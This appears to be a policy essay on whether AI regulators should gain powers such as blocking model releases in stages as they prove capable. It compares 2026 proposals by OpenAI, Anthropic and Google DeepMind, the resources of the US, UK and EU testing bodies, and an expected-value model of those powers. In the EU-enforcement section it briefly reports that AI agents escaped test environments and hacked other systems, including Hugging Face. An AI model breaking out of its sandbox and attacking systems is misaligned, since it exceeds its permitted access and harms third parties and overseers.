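# Granting AI regulators powers in stages as they demonstrate capacity

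## The proposal and the positions on it

Regulating AI in stages means giving a public agency powers over AI developers one at a time, as the agency shows that it can use each one. A new agency might begin by collecting reports, then test models, and gain the authority to stop a release only once its tests have proved reliable. The alternative is to grant that authority at the outset and let the agency learn as it works. The choice became an active dispute in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published plans for regulation within about five weeks of one another. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release "from Day 1", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted voluntary reviews that could become mandatory.

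Axios overstated what Amodei had asked for, but whether a regulator should have to demonstrate capacity before it gains powers is a real question, with risks either way. An agency that can block releases before it can test models properly may block harmless models and allow dangerous ones, but if it has to wait for that power, a dangerous model may be released in the meantime.

### Terms

The disputed rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and several proposals and laws set thresholds based on the total number of FLOPs used in training. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous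 capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. The powers to inspect weights, monitor compute, test models before release and block releases are intrusive because each lets an agency see inside a company's work or stop it.

Using such powers well takes two kinds of capacity. Technical capacity is the ability to reach correct findings about AI systems, and it depends on staff, tools, computing resources and methods. Institutional capacity is the ability to act well on those findings, and it depends on independence, money, sound procedure, security and a willingness to enforce. An agency can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, its biologists might establish that a model helps people make a pathogen, but its director might withhold the finding because a minister wants the model released. Regulators also fail through capture, when they start serving the firms they oversee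 instead of the public.

A capacity condition is a rule that makes a power start, grow or lapse according to what an agency has shown it can do. A calendar phase-in starts the power on a fixed date whether or not the agency is ready, so companies can plan around the date and nobody has to assess the agency first. A capacity condition protects against giving the power to an unready agency, but the power stays off until somebody judges that the agency has met the condition. Some of the 2026 proposals use the danger of the models as the trigger instead, so the rules tighten as AI becomes more capable, regardless of the agency's readiness.

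### Staging rules in the 2026 proposals

OpenAI proposes the most explicit capacity condition. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, it asks Congress to build up CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department. (The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until it was renamed in 2026.) Congress would first give the centre a permanent legal basis, funding, faster hiring, help from the national security agencies and access to classified computing. The most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release, but only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity".

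OpenAI would give CAISSI only an advisory role at the end of this sequence, once the centre has the capacity for it. CAISSI would evaluate models and recommend mitigations, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings with its response and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

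Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviews the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She describes it as a sequence with unstated prerequisites, since its main duties rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. She also warns that the order of events could leave a gap in regulation. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place, but a framework can be in place on paper for years before the agency can run it. During those years the state laws, some already in force, would no longer apply. The blueprint also contains no measure of "sufficient" capacity, so a government that disliked the mandate could leave it dormant by never declaring the centre ready.

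Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. At first, companies could choose to submit a model for review up to 30 days before its launch. The review could become compulsory soon after the test protocol, rather than the body itself, had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass the review to enter the US market, which would give the body a stronger power to block models than anything OpenAI offers.

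He does not say who would decide whether the protocol works or what standard of proof would apply. A robust protocol would give Congress evidence only of the body's technical capacity, not of whether it could resist pressure from the companies paying for it or protect their models from theft. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

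Hassabis would also introduce the tests in stages. The body would first develop them in consultation with the companies and "eventually" build its own held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot tune their models to pass. He does not make the mandatory stage wait for the held-out tests, so companies could be legally required to pass tests they had helped to write. The framework could also be "ratcheted up" if the danger became serious enough, to the point of coordinating a slowdown among the leading developers.

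Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) mixes all three kinds of trigger. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic proposes this calendar phase-in even though it concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

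The framework is much looser about the power to stop a release. Anthropic says there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers legislators several ways to do this. They could begin with a lighter-touch arrangement and revisit it as models become more capable and independent evaluation matures. The first trigger concerns danger and the second concerns the capacity of outside evaluators. The framework sets no level of skill that the agency itself must reach.

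Under one option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. These violations include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding in the company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Such an agency would need far less technical capacity because it would rely on other people's findings, though its staff would still have to recognise a bad evaluation.

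### What Amodei asked for

The "Day 1" summary has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation. Read alone, that paragraph supports Axios's version, but the list that follows it is more guarded. There Amodei asks for a power to "block or deter", limits it to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), ties it to a third party's assessment, and wants protection against political favouritism.

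The framework released with the essay goes further in the same direction. It includes a lighter-touch start and an option under which the agency could act only by suing. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's short public summary, repeats the offer of a lighter start.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, was even more restrictive. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It could do so only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthony Cimino,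 who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the framework into legislative language but did not include everything the company would like to see in law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Having an agency act through the courts partly serves the purpose of a capacity condition, one case at a time, because an agency with poor evidence will lose. But going to court takes time, and time may be short, which is presumably why the June framework would allow fast-track lawsuits or provisional orders in cases of imminent catastrophe.

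The June framework does not prevent a legislature from choosing the blocking option and putting it into effect immediately, so Amodei also does not belong among those who want the power to wait until the agency is ready. Hashim objects that the October draft has no stages, since Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and any strengthening would take another act of Congress.

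By November Amodei was asking for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In a passage quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he says government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secretive decisions. Government agencies, third parties they license, or both would do the testing. The power to block training is new, and it requires an agency to judge an unfinished model, which is harder than testing one that is ready for release. Amodei does not require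 the agency to show that it is ready before it receives this power. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wants federal law to serve mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

Amodei also favors stages, but he bases their timing on the level of danger. In the June essay he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic wanted only transparency rules, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and an early law might have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived and called for binding tests. He also foresaw stricter measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but advised against adopting them before then. Five months later he wanted government to be able to stop training runs. Agencies do not hire and equip themselves that quickly, so a schedule based on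 danger can call for new powers long before a regulator has the capacity to use them.

### Whether, when and who

Much of the argument conflates whether a power should exist, when it should start, and who should hold it. Axios, for example, matches Amodei with the FAA, Hassabis with FINRA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It chose the last because Altman had proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. These labels describe who would be in charge, but readers can easily take them for a ranking from strict to lenient, which the proposals do not follow.

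| Plan | Could anyone stop a release? | What would start the power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | No; testing becomes compulsory | "Sufficient" expertise and capacity at CAISSI | CAISSI tests, the developer decides |
| Anthropic, June | Yes, or fines would deter it | The legislature's choice, with a lighter start allowed | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
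| Hassabis, July | Yes, in the mandatory stage | Proof that the test protocol works | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| Amodei, November | Yes, and training and internal use as well | No readiness condition | The government, under a defined process |

OpenAI and Hassabis agree that mandatory testing should wait for proof of competence, but they disagree about whether anyone should have the authority to block releases. Amodei and Hassabis both want someone to have that authority, but differ on when it should start and who should hold it. A person who says that an agency is not ready to block releases may object only to the timing, or may oppose the power under any conditions. Asking what evidence of readiness would change their mind usually shows which.

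The US government and the companies have split along unexpected lines over who should hold the power. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a civilian scientific agency in charge, whereas the White House had just assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, saw merit in a FINRA-style body and preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn adds that the administration was reportedly considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The capacity conditions have to suit the kind of body that holds the power. An industry-funded body could probably pay for good engineers from the start but would have to prove its independence, while a government agency may find hiring engineers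 harder than proving independence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics reject the whole exchange as an industry writing its own rules. Axios notes that large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Kahn quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom. But he observes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why Amodei should set its pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, himself lists regulatory capture among the charges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn.

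The companies answer the complaint about start-ups by keeping them out of scope. Anthropic does this with the revenue and spending thresholds, and Hassabis does it by exempting every model below the frontier. These exemptions protect small firms only until they grow. Khan compares OpenAI's version to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the top tier.

FINRA's record is stronger evidence for the critics. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms and compiled its list from public information, so its count is open to argument, but the figure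 of zero comes from FINRA. The episode is relevant to any staged scheme because FINRA had the power and the information but did not act.

Khan's version of the objection bears directly on staging because it concerns the waiting period. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISSI would spend its early years working with developers on how to measure the risks, using measurements the developers supply. Whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and in her words "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". An agency could meet a purely technical capacity condition this way and be captured by the time it received its powers. Khan would still involve the companies, since they have most of the expertise, but she would have the agency publish its methods, get them independently validated and keep the final say over their content. A legislature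 could write all three requirements into the capacity condition.

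## What today's agencies may do and what they can do

Three existing agencies examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Their powers seem badly matched to their resources. The British institute has the most testers but no legal powers, while the AI Office has the strongest powers but has had trouble hiring. The American centre does not fit this pattern. The figures mostly support the comparison, but they come from different months and do not always count the same thing.

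### Legal powers

Only the AI Office can compel a developer to do anything, and the AI Act phased in that authority by date. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Companies had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and reduce the large-scale risks that the Act calls systemic. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office spent that first year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

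The powers to investigate and punish began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it had prepared the necessary structures and skills, but no outside body had to confirm this. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the office's powers in order of severity. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and the company must provide access, including to source code. The office can also start an evaluation when its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, and it can appoint panel members to do the work. Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk and, in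 the extreme case, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

These steps depend on the seriousness of a case rather than the office's skill. The office gained the power to recall a model on the same day as the power to demand a document. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the office will often be judging models that people already use. If a company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case without a penalty, much as it does in competition cases.

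On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In one of those incidents, days before the new powers began, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Cases opened in December would fall within that period and would roughly match the Commission's pace under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those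 rules taking effect, and that its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

CAISSI has no power to issue orders. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is awkward for a body that might one day regulate American technology companies itself.

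No statute sets out these duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's suspension of two Anthropic models the previous month. The US government can evidently stop a model, but different officials do the testing.

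An executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026) to the White House, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also told them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order did not make release conditional on the review. A month later, Transformer found the White House still pursuing voluntary standards, in which the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" role.

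Bills in Congress would give CAISSI a legal basis but not much more power. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's current work into law. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISSI license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow its recommendations.

AISI cannot make a company share a model either, and only new legislation could give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). British ministers have begun to consider laws in related areas. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published on 12 October 2026, the government proposed to examine how companies should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised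 in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary", but he could only ask developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

### Access to models

CAISI and AISI have no legal powers, so they depend on companies to give them access, which companies have done for most of the agencies' history. On 5 May 2026 the American centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the centre's total by then at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do. A test of the finished product might only measure how often it refuses. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details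 of these agreements from its website later in May without explanation.

In July 2026 DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The smaller American centre's total is higher, but it counts evaluations rather than models, and one model can be evaluated several times. Neither total reflects how deep the tests went, so both would be poor measures of capacity.

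AISI lost part of its access two months later. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. Politico revealed on 24 September that the reason was a White House request that Anthropic and OpenAI hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official, cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, said that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

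The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day the Cabinet Office confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had come out by 9 September, so AISI may have lacked access to that model for more than a month.

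A British law requiring access might not have prevented this. Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a request from its own, and could have complied with both by keeping the model off the British market. Still, the law would have made it impossible to refuse quietly and given ministers a requirement to enforce.

The AI Office has had such a law to rely on since August. Before then, it could only ask companies for information and access. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff. Virkkunen said requests for information and access would become mandatory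 from August. American pressure could still make the Commission hesitate. After it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### Money

Sources usually put CAISSI's budget at either $15 million or $10 million, depending on whether they count a loan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explained the higher figure in May 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, added about $5 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave the lower figure in November, leaving out the loan. The loan ended with the 2026 fiscal year in September, so $10 million may now be more accurate.

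Britain's AISI has an annual budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. In July, Transformer put American funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times that. The ratios differ because the outlets use different American figures, but they imply similar budgets for AISI.

The best available figure for the AI Office's funding is older. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million (then about $55 million) with AISI's initial £100 million ($135 million). Neither amount is clearly an annual budget, but they suggest that the AI Office has less money than AISI and considerably more than CAISI.

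The Institute for Progress estimated that the American centre needed $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The president's budget request for 2027 asked for $27 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million because House rules prevented its supporters from authorising more. The act would give the centre a legal basis for its work but, by the institute's estimate, too little money even for basic evaluations and standards.

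These estimates are for an advisory body that tests models and publishes standards. A body with the power to block releases would also need lawyers, investigators and staff to handle appeals, and the $84 million covers none of them.

### Staff, pay and hiring

AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By July 2026, according to DSIT, the technical staff had passed 100. CAISI is much smaller. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff, which would put the American centre below about 80 people if AISI is still roughly the size it was in August 2025. But Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and identifies its head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models.

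The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. In June, Virkkunen had told Parliament that the safety team had "over 40" members, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Even by her count, the office has well under half as many technical staff as AISI to examine the most capable models.

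The office missed its hiring target. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Seven months after that deadline it was still about 15 short. In autumn 2025 it also had no head for the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

Pay is part of the trouble. Transformer found the office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, when technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn more than a million dollars a year. Rigid EU pay scales leave little room to offer more. AISI can pay above normal civil service rates, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it too pays less than the private sector. In estimating what CAISSI should pay, the Institute for Progress assumed a typical technical salary of $195,200 and thought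 that senior researchers would need more. That figure is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and is well above the salaries on offer in Brussels.

The Commission employs only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of its 27 member states, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Recruitment in Brussels takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. AISI's founders designed it to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

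The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If it filled them all and assigned them to the safety and compliance units, those two units would grow from 72 to 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in them. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

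### Security and independence

Security is the hardest point to compare, because agencies publish little about their defences. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the National Cyber Security Centre and has listed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. The AI Office's safety unit has cybersecurity specialists. These connections and skills are useful, but they do not prove that any of the three agencies could stop a foreign government from obtaining a model through theft.

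The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 proposal, argued that some evaluations require an agency to host a model's weights on its own computers. To do this at an acceptable risk of theft, the American centre would need a facility able to withstand attacks by hostile states. The proposal put the cost of setting up an enlarged centre, including secure computing, at $155 million to $275 million. Even the lower figure is ten times the centre's budget in early 2026.

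CAISSI has also lost much of its independence during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in as director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, which led Budd, a Republican, to ask the administration to allow the research to be published where possible.

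In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials at the US AI testing centre would move to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. ABC News reported that critics feared politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

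Both could happen at once. AISI's influence comes partly from its closeness to political power, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The AI Office isn't independent of politics either, because it belongs to the Commission, which also has to manage the EU's relations with Washington. CAISSI differs from them in that it has lost its directors and its right to publish within a few months, with no statute to protect either.

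### Whether the strongest powers go with the weakest agency

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None | None | Demand information, evaluate, restrict, recall and fine, since August 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Compulsory on request |
| Staff | Probably under 80 | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical in July 2026 | 145 in July 2026; 38 in AI safety |
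| Budget | $10–15 million a year | Roughly $80–90 million a year | €46.5 million in a 2025 comparison |
| Pay and hiring | Federal scale, with some exceptions | Above civil service rates; open to most nationalities | Rigid scale; EU citizens only |
| Security | Classified testing possible | Close links to intelligence and cyber agencies | Cybersecurity specialists; support from ENISA |

Britain's AISI has the most money and technical staff of the agencies compared here, but no legal powers. Some evidence suggests that its resources produce results. Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by the American centre. But the centre may have shared findings in confidence, which weakens the comparison.

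The AI Office has struggled to hire, but it is not the weakest of the three agencies. CAISI appears to have fewer people and less money, and it has no powers. Much of AISI's lead dates from its first two years, and that lead has not been growing recently. AISI's technical staff grew from about 90 to just over 100 between August 2025 and July 2026, while the AI Office added up to 20 staff of all kinds over a slightly shorter period.

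Even so, the AI Office's headcount probably overstates its capacity. According to Transformer, the office has well over 100 responsibilities, many of them unrelated to frontier models, whereas AISI can concentrate on studying advanced AI. Christoph warned in May that pending changes to the AI Act would add more, including sole supervision of AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Legal powers also create work, since every formal demand needs a legal basis and a record that will survive a challenge in court. Touzet proposes concentrating the staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

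Transformer attributes the AI Office's hiring trouble to pay scales, citizenship rules and slow recruitment, all of which the EU could change without giving up any enforcement powers. There is no evidence in these figures that the powers themselves make hiring harder. In Britain, Parliament could give AISI the right to demand a model without changing how it hires. It is harder to predict whether companies would stay as open with AISI's testers once those testers could also penalise them.

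## How an agency's capacity changes the value of its powers

The same legal power can do good if one agency holds it and harm if another does. Suppose a legislature lets an agency take a copy of every frontier model, test it, and block its release if it seems dangerous. The agency will block some dangerous models, but it will also block some harmless ones, and thieves may steal a copy from its computers. Whether the public benefits depends on how dangerous the models are, how well the agency tests them, and how well it protects its copies.

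### The expected value of a power

The average gain or loss from using the power on one model is:

p·s·H − (1−p)·f·C − q·L

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the chance that the agency catches a dangerous model, and H is the harm that catching it prevents. The agency blocks a safe model with probability f, at a cost of C, and leaks the weights or other secrets it holds with probability q, causing a loss of L. Technical capacity raises s and lowers f. Security, which is part of institutional capacity, lowers q.

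Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous and the agency catches 60% of those, preventing a harm of 100 each time. It also blocks 10% of safe models, causing a loss of 2 each time. A leak causes a loss of 200. The table compares two agencies that test equally well but differ in security.

| | Leak chance 1% | Leak chance 0.1% |
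|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safe models blocked | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Leaks | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Total per model | about −1.0 | about +0.8 |

The leakier agency does more harm than good, even though its testers are competent. It would break even if its chance of a leak were about one in 200. The result also depends heavily on the assumed loss from a leak. If that loss were 100 instead of 200, the leakier agency would roughly break even.

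Most of the danger in this example comes from holding copies of the weights. If the agency tested the model on the company's own computers, it would hold much less that could leak, and with no leaks the power would be worth about +1.0 per model. An agency with poor security might therefore be fit to test and block models but unfit to store them. This is a reason to judge an agency's readiness for each power separately.

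The formula also connects the two competing triggers in the 2026 proposals, the danger of the models and the capacity of the agency. Take a novice agency that catches only 20% of dangerous models and blocks 30% of safe ones. Leaving leaks aside, its power is worth about −0.2 when 2% of models are dangerous and about +0.4 when 5% are, and it breaks even at roughly 3%. As models become more dangerous, an agency needs less skill before its power is worth having, which gives some support to Amodei's willingness to tighten the rules as the danger grows. But a more dangerous model would probably also do more harm if it leaked, so the agency would still need good security.

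People who disagree about staging may simply disagree about H, the harm from a dangerous model. Someone who puts H at 1,000 instead of 100 would immediately give even the novice agency the power to block models, provided it did not have to hold the weights. Someone who thinks that dangerous models are very rare, or that the loss from blocking a useful model is far greater than 2, would make the agency wait for that power.

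Only dangerous models that a company would otherwise have released should count toward s. If companies already heeded nine in ten correct warnings from an advisory agency, and ignored its mistaken ones, then adding a power to block would prevent a harm of only 0.12 per model, less than the 0.2 lost on safe models. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's plan to let the testers advise and the developer decide. Its weakness is that the correct warnings that companies ignore are most likely to be the ones that would cost them most to obey.

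### Learning by use

Agencies can improve with practice, so a power that does harm at first may still be worth granting. Suppose the novice agency gets the power now and, leaving leaks aside, uses it on one model a year. In its first year it catches 20% of dangerous models and blocks 30% of safe ones. By its second year it catches 60% and blocks 10%. If the agency instead gets the power a year later, it learns more slowly in the meantime because it has no real decisions to make. It then starts out catching 30% of dangerous models and blocking 20% of safe ones.

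| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | −0.2 | +1.0 | about +0.8 |
| Wait and learn a little | 0 | +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| Wait and learn as much | 0 | +1.0 | about +1.0 |

Starting now is better than the slow wait because one bad year leads to a much better second one. But if the agency could learn just as much without the power, waiting would be better, since the public would avoid the bad year. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate improve in step, waiting is better once the agency can get about 84% of the improvement without the power. Starting early is better than the slow wait only if the agency achieves at least about half of the improvement it hoped for.

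Much of the dispute therefore depends on what an agency can learn only by using a power. Technical skill seems to depend least on using powers. CAISI and AISI both gained their testing experience without any power over companies. An agency without powers can also record before each release whether it would have blocked the model, then see what happens. In one respect this is better training than real blocking, because the agency can check its false alarms, whereas an agency that blocks a model may never find out whether it was safe.

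An advisory agency does not learn to obtain evidence that a company wants to hide, defend a decision in court, or resist pressure from ministers. It can also practise only as long as others allow it, as AISI found when it lost access to new American models in September 2026. An agency could learn some of these skills by using a limited power, such as a right to demand documents, at less risk than with a power to block.

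An agency should not rely on learning by use for security, because a mistake could lead to the theft of a model that nobody can recall. Suppose the agency could cut its chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1% within a year, whether or not it held any weights during that time. If the example includes leaks, an immediate start would total about −1.4, while the slow wait would total roughly zero. Delay is right in this case, even though the agency would take longer to learn how to test models.

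### What the formula omits

The formula assigns the same harm to a dangerous model that the agency reviews but misses as to one it never reviewed. In practice, an official approval may lead customers, other regulators and the company itself to relax their own checks. If this added 20 units of harm for each dangerous model missed, the novice agency's first-year loss would grow from about 0.2 to 0.5. A weak agency misses more dangerous models, so it might do better to publish what it tested than to declare a model safe.

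The formula also assumes that mistakes are honest. A government could deliberately block a critic's model or clear an ally's, and skilled testers would not prevent this. Their work might even provide a more convincing pretext. In banking, some cross-country research links stronger supervisory powers to corrupt lending. Protection against abuse has to come from independence, published reasons and a right of appeal, so a capacity condition limited to technical skill would not reduce this risk.

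Companies will also respond to the agency. Some may make their models safer because they expect a competent test, which would lower p before the agency blocks anything. Others may keep their most capable models for internal use, which a test that applies only before public release would not cover.

Finally, the examples assume that an agency's capacity grows during a year of waiting. That growth takes money, which the legislature may have little reason to provide.

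### Who has a reason to build capacity

Political scientists have studied this problem with formal models of delegation, in which politicians write laws and officials carry them out. These models usually assume that officials are competent, so the threat of punishment can keep them close to the law. Huber and McCarty drop that assumption in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004). In their model, incapable officials may break the law even when they try to follow it, so to be reasonably sure of complying they have to aim well away from the policy they would prefer. At some point the effort isn't worth it, and they stop trying to comply.

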